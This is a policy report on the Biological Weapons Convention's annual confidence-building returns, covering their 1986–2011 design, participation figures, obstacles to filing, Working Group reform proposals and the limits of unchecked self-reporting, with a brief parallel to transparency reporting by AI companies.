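# Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention: Design, Participation and Lessons for AI Transparency

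## What states agreed to report, from 1986 to the 2011 forms

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty, in force since 1975, under which 189 countries (the "states parties", as of August 2025) have renounced biological weapons. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment for delivering them. The ban depends on purpose and rules out no particular germ, so a government may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. These two activities can look much alike from outside the building. The Convention has no verification system, so no inspectors visit and no independent body checks whether a party keeps its obligations.

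The parties exchange information each year through the confidence-building measures (CBMs), which began in 1987. Each government is supposed to send the United Nations a yearly "return", a set of forms about its high-containment laboratories, biodefence work, unusual outbreaks of disease, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the returns. Anyone writing rules for self-reporting by governments or AI companies will have to decide, as the parties did, what to ask, how firmly to ask it, and who pays for the paperwork.

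The CBMs reflect two articles of the treaty. Article V obliges the parties to consult and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty's aims or application. Article X gives them a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and a duty to facilitate it.

### Four measures in 1986, forms in 1987

About every five years the parties hold a Review Conference, which decides by consensus. At the Second Review Conference, in September 1986, they gave the new exchange a double aim: to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. As the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) sets out, they agreed on four measures:

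- A: data on research centres and laboratories that handle dangerous material under very high safety standards, or that specialise in permitted work directly related to the Convention.
- B: information on outbreaks of disease that seem to depart from the normal pattern.
- C: encouragement to publish the results of relevant research.
- D: promotion of contacts between scientists in the field.

Under Measures A and B, states report facts that might worry another government. Measures C and D describe good conduct more than they disclose information, and they appear to be the part of the agreement meant to serve Article X, which covers peaceful cooperation.

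The Conference put the measures in its final declaration rather than amending the treaty, so they are politically binding but not obligations under treaty law. The declaration says the parties "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", which is firmer than an invitation. The *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), interprets this wording as making participation "a requirement for all States Parties". It also acknowledges that the measures do not derive directly from the Convention's text, and governments still disagree about whether participation is required. Because parliaments had no amendment to ratify, the first returns could fall due within thirteen months of the Conference's close.

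The Conference had left the details to experts. Representatives of 39 states parties met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987, with a World Health Organization (WHO) specialist available to answer technical questions. They decided which research centres belonged under A and what made an outbreak abnormal enough to report under B, and drew up standard forms for A, B and D, but not for C. They set 15 October 1987 as the deadline for the first exchange. Later returns were due by 15 April each year and had to cover the previous calendar year, a rule that still applies.

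The states parties did not settle who would pay for the exchange. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to provide whatever services it needed. The UN Secretariat held that the states parties would cover the expense, so the services would cost the regular budget nothing, but the states parties never explicitly agreed to pay. For almost twenty years, UN staff did little more than compile and distribute the returns. They combined them, untranslated and unedited, into a single document that typically ran to over 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages, then sent printed copies to the parties' missions in New York and Geneva. They had no explicit authority to remind governments that missed the deadline or to help those that did not know how to fill in the forms.

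### The 1991 expansion

By the Third Review Conference in September 1991, some governments were openly expressing grave doubts about others' compliance. The BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) records concern about this and two practical responses. One was a group of experts to examine possible verification measures, whose work led to protocol negotiations, which failed in 2001. The other was a much longer reporting form for states to fill in.

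The parties wanted more states to take part and each state to report more. These aims conflict because every added question makes more work for a small ministry. To limit that work, the parties allowed nil returns. A cover sheet, usually called Form 0, lists the measures and lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each, so a country with no relevant laboratories can file in minutes. The sheet also lets readers distinguish a country that had nothing to report from one that did not answer.

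The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) reprints the forms in full. They keep most of the 1991 structure, and their value depends on the particular questions they contain.

**Form A, part 1** covers laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest containment level, meant for pathogens that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. For each facility, the government reports the name, responsible organisation, address, funding sources (including whether the defence ministry provides any of the money), number and floor area of the containment units, and scope of the work, including the types of organism. A foreign government that has noticed a heavily guarded building with elaborate air filters can learn from the form who owns it and what its owners say it is for. A country with no BSL-4 laboratory reports only the highest biosafety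 level in use on its territory.

**Form A, part 2**, new in 1991, covers biodefence, which is research on protecting people against biological attack. Suspicion is strongest here because a defensive programme may study how virulent a pathogen is and how it behaves as an aerosol, which an attacker would also want to know. The state first declares whether it has a programme. If it does, it describes the programme's aims, total funding, use of contractors and chain of command, and completes a separate sheet for every facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the work. This sheet is the most searching part of the return. It covers laboratory floor area at each biosafety level; staff numbers, broken down by military or civilian status and by role (scientist, engineer, technician or administrator); spending on research, on development, and on testing and evaluation; the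 past year's publications; the organisms under study; and any outdoor work with biological aerosols. A reader can compare these figures with one another and with the previous year's. A sudden growth in staff without a matching rise in publications, for example, could at least be raised under Article V.

**Form B** covers abnormal outbreaks. Its thirteen headings include the suspected source, the causative agent, the symptoms, the number of deaths and the measures taken. According to the instructions, a report matters most when nobody can readily find the cause, when the agent is foreign to the region, or when the disease appears near a laboratory subject to Form A. The last case shows that the parties had in mind the suspicion that an unusual cluster of illness is really an accident at a secret weapons site. An early explanation with case numbers might prevent that suspicion. The parties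 are supposed to submit a first report promptly and follow it up in the annual return.

**Measure C**, which addresses secrecy itself, still has no form. It recommends that basic research in the biosciences generally be unclassified, and that applied research be unclassified as far as national and commercial interests allow. It also encourages governments to describe their publication policy. **Measure D**, on contacts between scientists, continued in amended form.

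On **Form E**, states declare whether they have legislation, regulations or other measures on the activities that the Convention bans, and on exports and imports of dangerous organisms and toxins. They answer yes or no in a grid, which includes a column for changes since the previous year, and must be ready to provide the texts on request. A "yes" shows other parties that the state has at least turned its promise into rules for the companies and people under its control, but not whether it enforces them.

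In **Form F**, each government declares whether it has run offensive or defensive biological programmes since 1 January 1946, when they ran and what they involved. For offensive programmes, this covers production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling and the destruction of agents and weapons. The concern is that a state that once had a weapons programme and has never described its end may have kept the stocks or the teams. Form F is also the most awkward part of the return to fill in honestly, because it is the only part in which a government might admit to something the Convention now forbids.

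On **Form G**, a state lists the plants that make vaccines it has licensed for human use, giving each plant's name, address, and the diseases covered. Vaccine makers may grow microbes in bulk, using equipment that could in principle serve a weapons programme, so other states are more likely to question an undeclared plant than a declared one.

### New procedure in 2006, minor edits in 2011

The forms did not change at the next three review conferences. The BWC Implementation Support Unit suggests that the Fourth, in 1996, may have left them alone because parallel talks on strengthening the Convention were also considering confidence-building measures. The Fifth ended in 2002 without a final declaration. At the Sixth, in 2006, several states proposed revisions, but the parties could not agree on any of them and improved the procedure instead.

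The states parties created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office in Geneva within UNODA, which took over the returns in 2007. Every state party was to name a national point of contact, a person or office responsible for preparing the return. The ISU was to notify these contacts at least three months before the April deadline, match requests for help with offers, and report each year on how many states had filed. Electronic forms and a password-protected website replaced the thousand-page bundle. Under the 1987 arrangements, nobody had the job of making the exchange work, and these administrative changes addressed that problem. The parties did not give the ISU a mandate to analyse the contents of the returns, and it still has none.

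The Seventh Review Conference, in December 2011, did revise the forms, within narrow limits.

| Part of the return | Dates from | Revision in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Form 0 (cover sheet) | 1991 | New column for the year of the last declaration |
| A, part 1 (laboratories) | 1986 | Separate short form for states without a BSL-4 laboratory |
| A, part 2 (biodefence) | 1991 | Small changes of wording |
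| B (outbreaks) | 1986 | One of its two forms dropped; web links to outbreak reports now suffice |
| C (publication) | 1986 | None |
| D (contacts) | 1986 | Deleted, with its substance moved next to Form 0 |
| E (legislation) | 1991 | Biosafety and biosecurity added |
| F (past programmes) | 1991 | None |
| G (vaccine plants) | 1991 | None |

Germany, Norway and Switzerland brought a full set of amendments to the Conference after three workshops and a long e-mail discussion among more than 70 experts. In *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, Pearson and Sims reviewed the set line by line and counted some thirteen changes that the parties accepted and twenty-four that they refused. For example, the three governments wanted to drop Form C and keep Form D, but the Conference did the reverse. Pearson and Sims most regret the refusal of an amendment on biodefence. In 1991 people understood the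 term to mean military programmes, but several states built up civilian ones after the anthrax letters of 2001. The amendment would have made clear that Form A, part 2 covers both, which the heading still leaves unclear.

The forms had not changed again by August 2025. A United Nations (2025) transcript records the chief of the ISU telling the Working Group that even the 2011 edits were minor and that the system was essentially the one from 1991. The Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group in 2022 to propose ways of strengthening the Convention, and several delegations there wanted the forms reviewed. The mandate reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) requires the group to adopt its recommendations, including any on the forms, by consensus and then put them before the states parties, at the Tenth Review Conference or at an earlier special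 conference.

### Filling in a return

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry is the point of contact for a country that has never filed. The country has one BSL-4 laboratory under the health ministry, a biodefence programme of thirty people at an army medical institute, and one plant that makes measles vaccine. The ISU's notice arrives by mid-January. UNODA advises the official to convene the relevant ministries that month, follow up in early February with any that have not replied, and have a full draft by mid-March, which leaves a few weeks to resolve gaps and contradictions. UNODA also supplies model letters to the health, agriculture, defence and legal authorities, because the official will personally know almost none of the answers.

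The health ministry provides Form A, part 1. UNODA's guide reproduces Australian entries as a model, and they show how much detail a cooperative state gives. For the National High Security Quarantine Laboratory in Melbourne, Australia declared one high-security laboratory of 90 square metres with two portable isolation units, named the health departments that fund it, stated that it takes no defence money, and described its work as chiefly the diagnosis of suspected imported viral diseases. Half a page is enough. Our official writes something similar and skips the short form for countries without a BSL-4 laboratory. (New Zealand, which had none, used that form to declare a level-3 laboratory near Wellington.)

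Form A, part 2 takes the longest to complete. The official answers "yes" to the opening question, and the defence ministry supplies the programme's aims, budget and organisation chart. If the army institute pays a university for a tenth of the work, the official reports that share and its subject. The university needs its own facility sheet only if the programme takes up a substantial part of its resources, and the form gives no threshold for "substantial". The institute certainly needs a sheet, so its building manager has to measure the laboratories, its personnel office has to sort thirty people into categories, and its scientists have to list their papers. UNODA recommends that the official also ask the interior ministry whether it funds any biodefence research for civil protection, although the parties never agreed to say that such work belongs on the form.

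The remaining forms take less time. The health and agriculture ministries report no abnormal outbreak, so the official ticks "nothing to declare" for Form B on the cover sheet. If there had been an outbreak, a link to a report on a national or WHO website could have been enough. For measure C, the official writes a paragraph on what the laboratory and the institute publish. The justice ministry answers the sixteen yes-or-no questions on Form E. On Form F, the official enters the date the Convention took effect for the country, answers "no" for offensive programmes, and gives the dates and content of earlier defensive work. On Form G, the official enters the vaccine plant's name, its address and "measles". The form does not ask whether the plant also makes a vaccine for cattle.

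The official fills in Form 0 last because it summarises the others. The BWC Implementation Support Unit has found that governments use the form's "nothing new to declare" box in different ways, which makes the Unit's statistics harder to interpret. Next year the official can tick that box for Form F, enter the year of this first declaration, and spend the time saved on the biodefence figures, which change annually.

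States can submit the return through the ISU's online platform, by e-mail or on paper, in any of the six official UN languages. If the institute's figures are late, the official may send what is ready by 15 April and the rest later. UNODA advises that a late return is much better than none.

According to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* web page, a state tells the ISU with each submission whether the return is to be public or restricted. Anyone can read a public return, but only states parties can read a restricted one, and they may not pass it on without the permission of the state that filed it. The defence ministry will probably prefer restriction, because the return contains the address, floor plan figures and organisms of its institute. But hostile neighbours in the Convention can still read a restricted return, while researchers, journalists and the country's own public, who might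 have compared it with other sources, cannot. Of the returns that had reached the ISU by mid-August 2025, 65 per cent were restricted, according to the United Nations transcript.

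## How many states report, and why the others do not

Although 39 governments had helped to design the forms, only 17 filed a return in 1987. The number passed 40 in 1991, reached 52 in 1996 and then fell to 35 in 2003. By 2010 it had doubled to 71, and it hardly changed until 2016, when it rose to 83. In 2021, 92 states filed, the first time that half of the parties had taken part. These totals come from the country-by-country tables of the BWC Implementation Support Unit. For later years, CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the Convention's meetings, gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024.

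By mid-August 2025 the ISU had received 102 returns, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. The chief of the ISU predicted a new record, with good reason, because another 25 returns had arrived in the last months of 2024.

### What to count

Participation is usually measured by the number of returns in a year. The United Nations transcript of the ISU's August 2025 briefing supports several other measures, which give very different impressions of participation.

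| Measure, as of mid-August 2025 | States | Share of the 189 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever filed | 154 | 81% |
| Filed in 2025 | 102 | 54% |
| Filed in 2025 by the 15 April deadline | 67 | 35% |
| Filed in every year from 2020 to 2025 | 63 | 33% |
| Filed a public return in 2025 | about 36 | 19% |

Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, but CBW Events, in its report of 14 August, gives 101 returns from the ISU's website, so the main figure is sound. Late returns will since have raised every figure except the one for on-time returns.

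Four in five parties have taken part in the exchange, but an outsider can read the current return of only one in five. The last line of the table is calculated from the 35 per cent of returns that states made public. That share has not grown with participation. Between 2017 and 2021, when 78 to 92 states filed each year, they made 35 to 40 per cent of returns public, or between 27 and 37 a year. The extra returns of recent years have therefore added little, if anything, to what researchers and journalists can see.

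Regular filing matters because much of a return's value comes from comparing it with the previous year's. Nine states filed every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the others have gaps, some of them long.

The most encouraging change is the fall in the number of states that have never filed, from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to the ISU. The fall is still large if measured from the 55 shown in the Unit's own country tables for the end of 2020. The higher number probably includes the six states that have joined the Convention since then.

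These measures don't reflect what the returns contain. A cover sheet with "nothing to declare" ticked for every item counts as one return, the same as a full set of forms from a country with a large biodefence programme.

### Who is missing

Participation was uneven across continents in 2021, the last year the ISU's country tables cover. Asia here includes Turkey, Cyprus and the Caucasus.

| Region | Parties | Filed in 2021 | Share | Had never filed by the end of 2021 |
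|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Europe | 44 | 36 | 82% | 3 |
| Asia | 46 | 29 | 63% | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32 | 12 | 38% | 10 |
| Africa | 46 | 11 | 24% | 25 |
| Oceania | 13 | 2 | 15% | 9 |

All 27 members of the European Union filed. None of the eleven Pacific island parties did, and Cuba was the only one of the twelve Caribbean island parties to do so. Nearly half of the states that had never filed by 2021 were African. States that have begun filing since then must have closed some of these gaps.

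Wealth partly explains which states report, but the link is loose. Afghanistan, Mali and Mozambique filed in 2021, while Iceland, Kuwait and Monaco did not. Size also matters. Many of the missing states are very small and probably have little to declare, so less information is lost than their number suggests. The absence of larger states matters more. Indonesia filed four returns and then none from 2017 to 2021, and Viet Nam had never filed by then.

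### Why states do not file

States that do not file seldom explain why. In meetings in 2012 and 2013, the parties agreed that it would be useful to encourage these states to give their reasons, and that the chair's annual reminder should ask about obstacles. The ISU reported in January 2022 that it had received little information on the reasons, and its chief said much the same in August 2025. Most of what is known about non-filing therefore comes from governments that file or attend workshops.

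The best evidence of this kind is a poll the ISU took at a workshop for national contact points in Geneva in late 2024. About 90 states parties attended, and around 60 participants answered. Of the respondents, 42 per cent had worked on the returns for only one or two years. A third spent more than two weeks on their country's return, and another 20 per cent spent two weeks. Only 18 per cent felt confident, while 33 per cent thought they could manage, 39 per cent had basic knowledge but wanted guidance, and 10 per cent would need significant help. The poll surely overstates how well prepared states are, because a state that has not named a contact point had nobody to send. In January 2022, 54 of the 183 parties had not named one.

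Governments have also told the ISU about particular obstacles to reporting. Some lack staff, time or technical knowledge. In many countries, the contact point has no legal mandate to demand information from other parts of government, and there is no standing committee through which to request it. An official in the foreign ministry can write to the army's medical institute, but if the institute does not reply, the official may be unable to do anything more before the 15 April deadline.

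At the Working Group in August 2025, Bhutan's delegate said that the main problem for many states with few technical staff and little institutional continuity is a lack of sustained capacity, not a lack of political will. Other delegations agreed. Bhutan has some standing to say this because it filed every year from 2017 to 2021 with a small administration. But its record also shows that a small administration can file, and a shortage of staff can hardly be what stops Iceland. Nor does a shortage of staff fully explain why a country with no relevant laboratories would not send in the cover sheet, although an official still has to ask enough ministries to be sure that there is nothing to declare.

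The capacity explanation also does not easily explain the states that started and stopped. By the end of 2021, twenty parties had filed exactly one return and then failed to file in a later year. The chief of the ISU regards the first return as the hardest, which must be right for a newcomer, but these twenty had already filed theirs. Perhaps the one official who knew the forms moved to another post, which would fit the inexperience reported in the poll. Or perhaps the government saw no result from its effort and did not repeat it.

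The rewards of reporting are hard to see. CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the exchange achieves may reduce the number of returns. The most tangible benefits are domestic, and a ministry can appreciate them only after doing the work. A government that compiles a return learns what is going on in its own laboratories, brings together ministries that rarely talk to one another, and may discover needs for which it could request foreign assistance.

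States that do not report face no penalty. The article *BWC confidence-building measures* attributes this to the treaty's lack of institutional capacity to support or enforce the parties' commitments. The website behind UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) names the states that have filed, so anyone can work out which have not, but there are few occasions to embarrass them. The annual Meeting of States Parties is supposed to consider the ISU's report on participation, but according to CBW Events (2025), the meetings since 2022 have been brief and procedural because Russia's objections over the role of observers have blocked the rules of procedure. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days and finished on the first, according to its *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

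Lack of capacity and lack of will seem to work together. A ministry with three people and a dozen international reports to write has to prioritize, and it will tend to leave until last a report that brings no visible benefit and carries no penalty if missed. Staff shortages limit how many reports the ministry can write, while its priorities determine which ones it skips. For a handful of richer states, low priority is probably the main reason they do not report.

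### What the rise since 2020 shows

Training appears to have helped, as would be expected if lack of capacity is a large part of the problem. Since 2022 the ISU has run 55 training activities for 1,888 participants from 145 states parties and one state outside the Convention. Over roughly the same period, returns have risen to record levels, and the number of first-time filers has grown from one in 2020 to nine in the first eight months of 2025. The chief of the ISU called the increase "very much the result of increased outreach" and also credited heightened interest among governments.

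The timing supports only part of this claim. Returns doubled between 2003 and 2010 without any comparable programme, and most of that growth came before the ISU took over the exchange in 2007. The totals for 2020 and 2021 were already records, when the Unit had held only a few online sessions. Other things also changed after 2021. A Review Conference met in 2022, the Working Group has discussed the subject since 2023, and a rebuilt electronic platform opened in March 2024. The small peak in 2016, also a Review Conference year, suggests that attention alone can raise the number of returns.

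Selection is a bigger problem, because the ISU trains states that ask for training, and a government that asks has presumably already begun to think about filing. Some would have filed anyway. Training is also not enough by itself. If people from 145 parties had taken part and 102 parties had filed in 2025 by mid-August, at least 43 parties had sent someone to a training event but not filed. New filers do not account for the whole increase. There were 31 more returns in 2024 than in 2019, and at least a dozen of them must have come from states that had filed before and lapsed.

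Training has probably helped, above all with first returns, because an official who has never seen the forms would probably struggle to start without guidance. Nobody can tell from the totals how much it has helped. A better test would compare filing before and after each country's first training with filing by countries still waiting for theirs, and the ISU should have the records to do this. Donors voluntarily fund most of the outreach, and the chief of the ISU warned that the gains could reverse if they stopped. A funding cut may come before anyone makes the comparison, and a fall in returns after it would be better evidence that training works than the rise has been.

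### Voluntary or required

Governments have never agreed on whether filing a return is a commitment or voluntary. The ISU, like UNODA in its guide, reads the 1986 wording strictly, to mean that every party "is to provide" a return each year, even if it has nothing to declare.

Algeria, by contrast, told the Working Group in August 2025 that the measures are voluntary by nature. Later language gives this reading some support. Review Conferences since 1986, and the UN General Assembly in its yearly resolution on the Convention, have urged or called upon states to file, which usually suggests that states are not already bound to do so. This is not decisive, since diplomats often urge states to do what they have promised. Algeria itself files annually and describes doing so as part of its adherence to the Convention, so its view that the measures are voluntary does not seem to keep it from filing.

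CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes much repetition of old positions on this point and reports that a number of speakers supported ending the dispute by making returns mandatory. A legal duty would remove the ambiguity. It could also help with one practical obstacle, because a government under a treaty obligation has a stronger case for a national law requiring agencies to answer the contact point's questions. But it would not provide staff, and on current numbers it would put dozens of mostly poor states in breach as soon as it applied to them.

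Making the return binding would also need an agreement that the parties have been unable to reach since the protocol negotiations failed in 2001. Some delegations would rather work on verification than on better CBMs. Switzerland proposed to wait and, if the parties do start to develop declarations for a verification system, to consider then which parts of the present return should become binding.

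### Remedies and what they cost

The least demanding remedy is step-by-step filing, which Japan has promoted for years. A state sends the forms for which it has information and adds the rest in later years, so a contact point blocked by one ministry can still file what the others have supplied. In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed to consider this approach, on the understanding that a "less than perfect" return would have no negative consequences. The UK has pointed out that the electronic platform already allows step-by-step filing.

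A state that files step by step could submit the easy forms every year, count as a participant and never reach the biodefence form. Several delegations therefore insisted in August 2025 that step-by-step filing should be a transition to full returns. The annual totals count partial and complete returns together, so a rise in participation could hide a fall in completeness unless the ISU reports the two separately.

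Contact points change so often that training has to be repeated just to maintain existing knowledge, and voluntary contributions are a poor way to fund a permanent need. The ISU has suggested that the parties consider paying part of the cost from their assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that all of them must pay. Iran wanted online courses and voluntary funding. Bhutan also asked for online modules, in all six UN languages, but saw great benefit in training within countries and regions.

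Changing the forms involves a more awkward trade-off between making them easy to complete and making them informative to other governments. Asking for more detail might drive away states that already struggle to report. Most current proposals would add to the forms. Russia wants a new form for military biomedical work that a state conducts on another country's territory, and wants Form G extended to plants that make animal vaccines. Others would ask for short descriptions of national laws on Form E instead of yes-or-no answers. The UK favours a simpler cover sheet but fuller forms for laboratories, legislation and vaccine plants.

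That combination has some merit. A state with nothing to declare has to complete only the cover sheet, while the fuller forms would fall mainly on countries with more laboratories and, usually, more officials. Form E is the exception, because every state has laws to describe. Bhutan asked that the ISU consult states that have trouble filing before anyone revises the forms, which would be a simple way to find out what makes filing difficult.

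### The Working Group's text

The chair of the BWC Working Group put most of these ideas into a draft of October 2025. Under it, the ISU would:

- set up a comprehensive training programme, with regular courses paid for from both assessed and voluntary contributions;
- improve the electronic platform and look for overlaps with other reports that states already write;
- run an informal assistance network of experts whom governments nominate and fund;
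- compile factual information on the returns, so that states could identify trends and needs.

Under the draft, states that had difficulty filing could do so step by step as an interim measure. All parties would report any participation in international assistance projects. A review of the forms would begin at the Tenth Review Conference and be repeated once in every five-year cycle. The draft also provided for voluntary transparency measures beyond the returns, and for an online platform to collect lessons from them. Germany had suggested measures such as laboratory visits and peer reviews of legislation.

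Most of this is aimed at building capacity. The draft's section on confidence-building would not make filing mandatory or attach a consequence to not filing. It also would not give a contact point authority over other ministries, which only national governments can grant.

The parties readily accepted much of the section but disagreed on how to revise the forms. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair offered a new paragraph in February 2026, and delegations disagreed over whether it should list past proposals. Some had strongly opposed a list of voluntary transparency measures elsewhere in the text, and others replied that either both subjects should have a list or neither should. In August, Russia was still pressing for language that would ensure consideration of past proposals, including its own on overseas military laboratories.

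Peru led the search for a compromise. On 21 August 2026, the last day of the session, its delegate presented a paragraph balancing changes to the CBMs against voluntary measures. Iran and the United States both asked for more time, and the chair remarked that it was novel for them to agree. A UN transcript of the closing meeting shows that Australia then also asked for time, because its small delegation had not been able to follow all the parallel groups. Australia withdrew its reservation later that afternoon and the paragraph was accepted, which completed provisional agreement on the whole section on confidence-building.

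That agreement is *ad referendum*, meaning that no party has to stand by what it accepted in August unless the parties adopt the full report. By the end of the session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the issues that remained open, including trade sanctions, the fund for international assistance, and the role of consensus in the new bodies. These have little to do with the annual returns, but disagreement over any of them could block the proposals on training and step-by-step filing. The Working Group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its report is due to go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

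## What an unchecked report can and cannot show

A government can file a return on time every year and still tell other governments very little. The return may omit information or contain false statements. It may answer every question truthfully, but the forms may not cover the activity that matters. Or the return may be good, but nobody reads it. These failures are discovered in different ways, and some may never be discovered.

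### Missing and false entries

The fullest evidence on the quality of returns comes from interviews. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Matthew Shearer and four colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts, including ISU staff. The researchers used a loose interview guide, sorted the responses under 73 codes, and focused on themes that came up in at least 10 of the 37 interviews, plus some they chose themselves.

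The sample leans towards governments that take the exchange seriously. Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly, and about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The study is therefore a better guide to what experienced participants think of the returns than to how common any fault is.

Many interviewees worried about inaccurate or missing information. Several argued that states share only what they want to because no law obliges them to do more. Interviewees also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. If so, a well-informed government seldom learns much from a return, though having one may save some searching. Interviewees worried most that certain states would deliberately conceal banned work. But Shearer and colleagues do not name these states or describe any false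 entry, so the interviews are evidence of distrust, not of how often governments lie.

Many faults are innocent. Governments differ over what counts as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and a small office may have no time to check what other ministries send it. A reader cannot tell from the return alone whether an omission was innocent or deliberate. Suppose a defence ministry pays a private company to study an anthrax vaccine and the official compiling the return never hears of it. Because nobody was hiding the project, another government might notice the gap from a published paper in which the company's scientists thank the ministry, or from a public budget that lists the contract.

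A government that is hiding a project will try to remove such traces, and it can keep its returns consistent from year to year. Exposure then has to come from outside the exchange, such as from intelligence, a defector or an accident. Even then, the other parties may have no agreed way to settle the matter. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gave an example in *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011), an expert discussion published by the BioWeapons Prevention Project. After people fell ill with anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States asked for clarification. The Soviet Union explained how the outbreak had happened and considered that it had met its duty to consult under Article V. The United States replied that consultation would not be complete until it received an explanation it could accept. There was no procedure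 for judging how much one side could ask or the other had to show.

This was eight years before the first returns. Form B would have put the Soviet explanation in writing but given the United States no way to test it.

### Activities outside the forms

Some gaps arise because the forms omit relevant activities. A reader cannot find these gaps by studying a return, because a return can be complete without mentioning those activities. Finding them requires comparing the forms with what laboratories, companies and armies actually do.

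For example, Form G, which covers vaccine plants, leaves out those that make only animal vaccines and those that make human vaccines solely under another country's licence. The BWC Implementation Support Unit lists proposals to close both gaps. Several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed saw reasons to want information on animal vaccine plants, while others doubted that it would identify plants a state could convert to weapons work.

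Russia's proposal for a new form on military laboratories abroad is more contentious. In August 2025, Russia called the lack of any reporting on these laboratories a serious deficiency, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The proposal found limited support in the interviews. Several interviewees considered it politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation, which would particularly harm poorer countries. One was interested in the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that the answers would feed disinformation. These are good reasons to be careful about how a form is worded and how the answers are used, but they do not show that the existing forms cover the laboratories' work.

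The biggest gap is probably in the coverage of laboratories below the highest containment level. At the same meeting, Belarus asked for more information about Biocity, a biotechnology park in Lithuania, and hoped that Lithuania would provide it through the CBMs. Belarus described laboratories there as at least BSL-3, but the detailed laboratory form covers only BSL-4. Unless the park has a BSL-4 laboratory or does biodefence work, Lithuania could complete its return properly without describing the research there.

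Several interviewees pointed out that scientists can do high-consequence research at lower containment levels. Modern methods also let them do with small quantities what once required large-scale production, so floor area and staff numbers reveal less than they did in 1991. Extending the form to every BSL-3 laboratory would not easily fix this. Diplomats negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s considered a similar idea, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1996) records the problems: many countries did not license such laboratories, some rooms met the standard only for short periods, and a general rule might have covered too many irrelevant sites.

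### Who reads the returns

The ISU may not analyse what the returns contain, so each government has to do its own reading. In its late-2024 poll of about 60 contact points, the Unit also asked whether they looked at other states' returns. The United Nations transcript gives the results:

| How often contact points read other states' returns | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 29% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
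| Sometimes | 34% |
| Regularly | 7% |

Seven per cent of 60 is about four people. The poll suggests that most of those who know the forms best make little use of the results. It does not cover all readers, though, because an intelligence analyst or a defence ministry may study the returns without telling the contact point. By August 2025 the electronic platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 states parties. The other 63 parties had none, and presumably could not open restricted returns there.

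Language is one obstacle to reading the returns. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reported in 2022 that there was no budget for translation. Two-thirds of the 437 returns filed from 2017 to 2021 were in English, and most of the rest were in Spanish, French or Russian. One person told Shearer and colleagues that translating everything by hand was once estimated to cost around $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. The rebuilt platform offers machine translation, but only for public returns, because it relies on outside software. Most returns are restricted, so a government that wants to read one in an unfamiliar language still has to arrange its own translation.

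Governments that read the returns do so selectively. Interviewees described looking at returns from neighbours, at those from states they suspected, or at a single form such as the one on past weapons programmes. Few delegations reported asking the state concerned follow-up questions. Selective reading makes the other failures worse, because even an obvious omission will go unnoticed in a return that nobody reads.

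Lentzos called the pattern "submit and forget" and proposed that the parties discuss the returns together, in private, at their annual meetings. When the ISU put a similar idea to the contact points in 2024, 77 per cent saw value in it. A joint session would have an advantage over private questions because every party would hear the answer. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who had worked at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), agreed in principle but warned in the BioWeapons Prevention Project exchange that such reviews might stay superficial. He thought governments would talk more freely about how they were carrying out the treaty, with technical help on offer, than about whether they were complying with it.

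Even a modest review depends on which sources the reviewers may use. Switzerland wanted the ISU's proposed compilation of factual information to have a "qualitative dimension". Iran asked that the compilation exclude open sources. This exclusion would prevent the ISU from comparing a return with published papers or company websites, which is how an outsider would be most likely to catch an innocent omission.

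### Why officials say that returns cannot assess compliance

The chief of the ISU told the Working Group in August 2025 that the CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and that they were not designed to assess compliance. "Declaration" here means a formal statement that inspectors can check under a verification system.

One reason is that the ban depends on purpose, a principle that CBW Events calls the "general purpose criterion". A return describes buildings, staff and organisms, and gives the government's account of what they are for. A reader who doubts the state's intent has only that account to go on. The Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control argued in the 2011 exchange that the choice of pathogen cannot establish intent either, except probably for smallpox.

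Another reason is political. Many governments want a legally binding verification system and do not want the returns mistaken for one. Iran, Algeria and the African Group all made this point in August 2025. Russia added that the CBMs cannot be used to assess any state's compliance.

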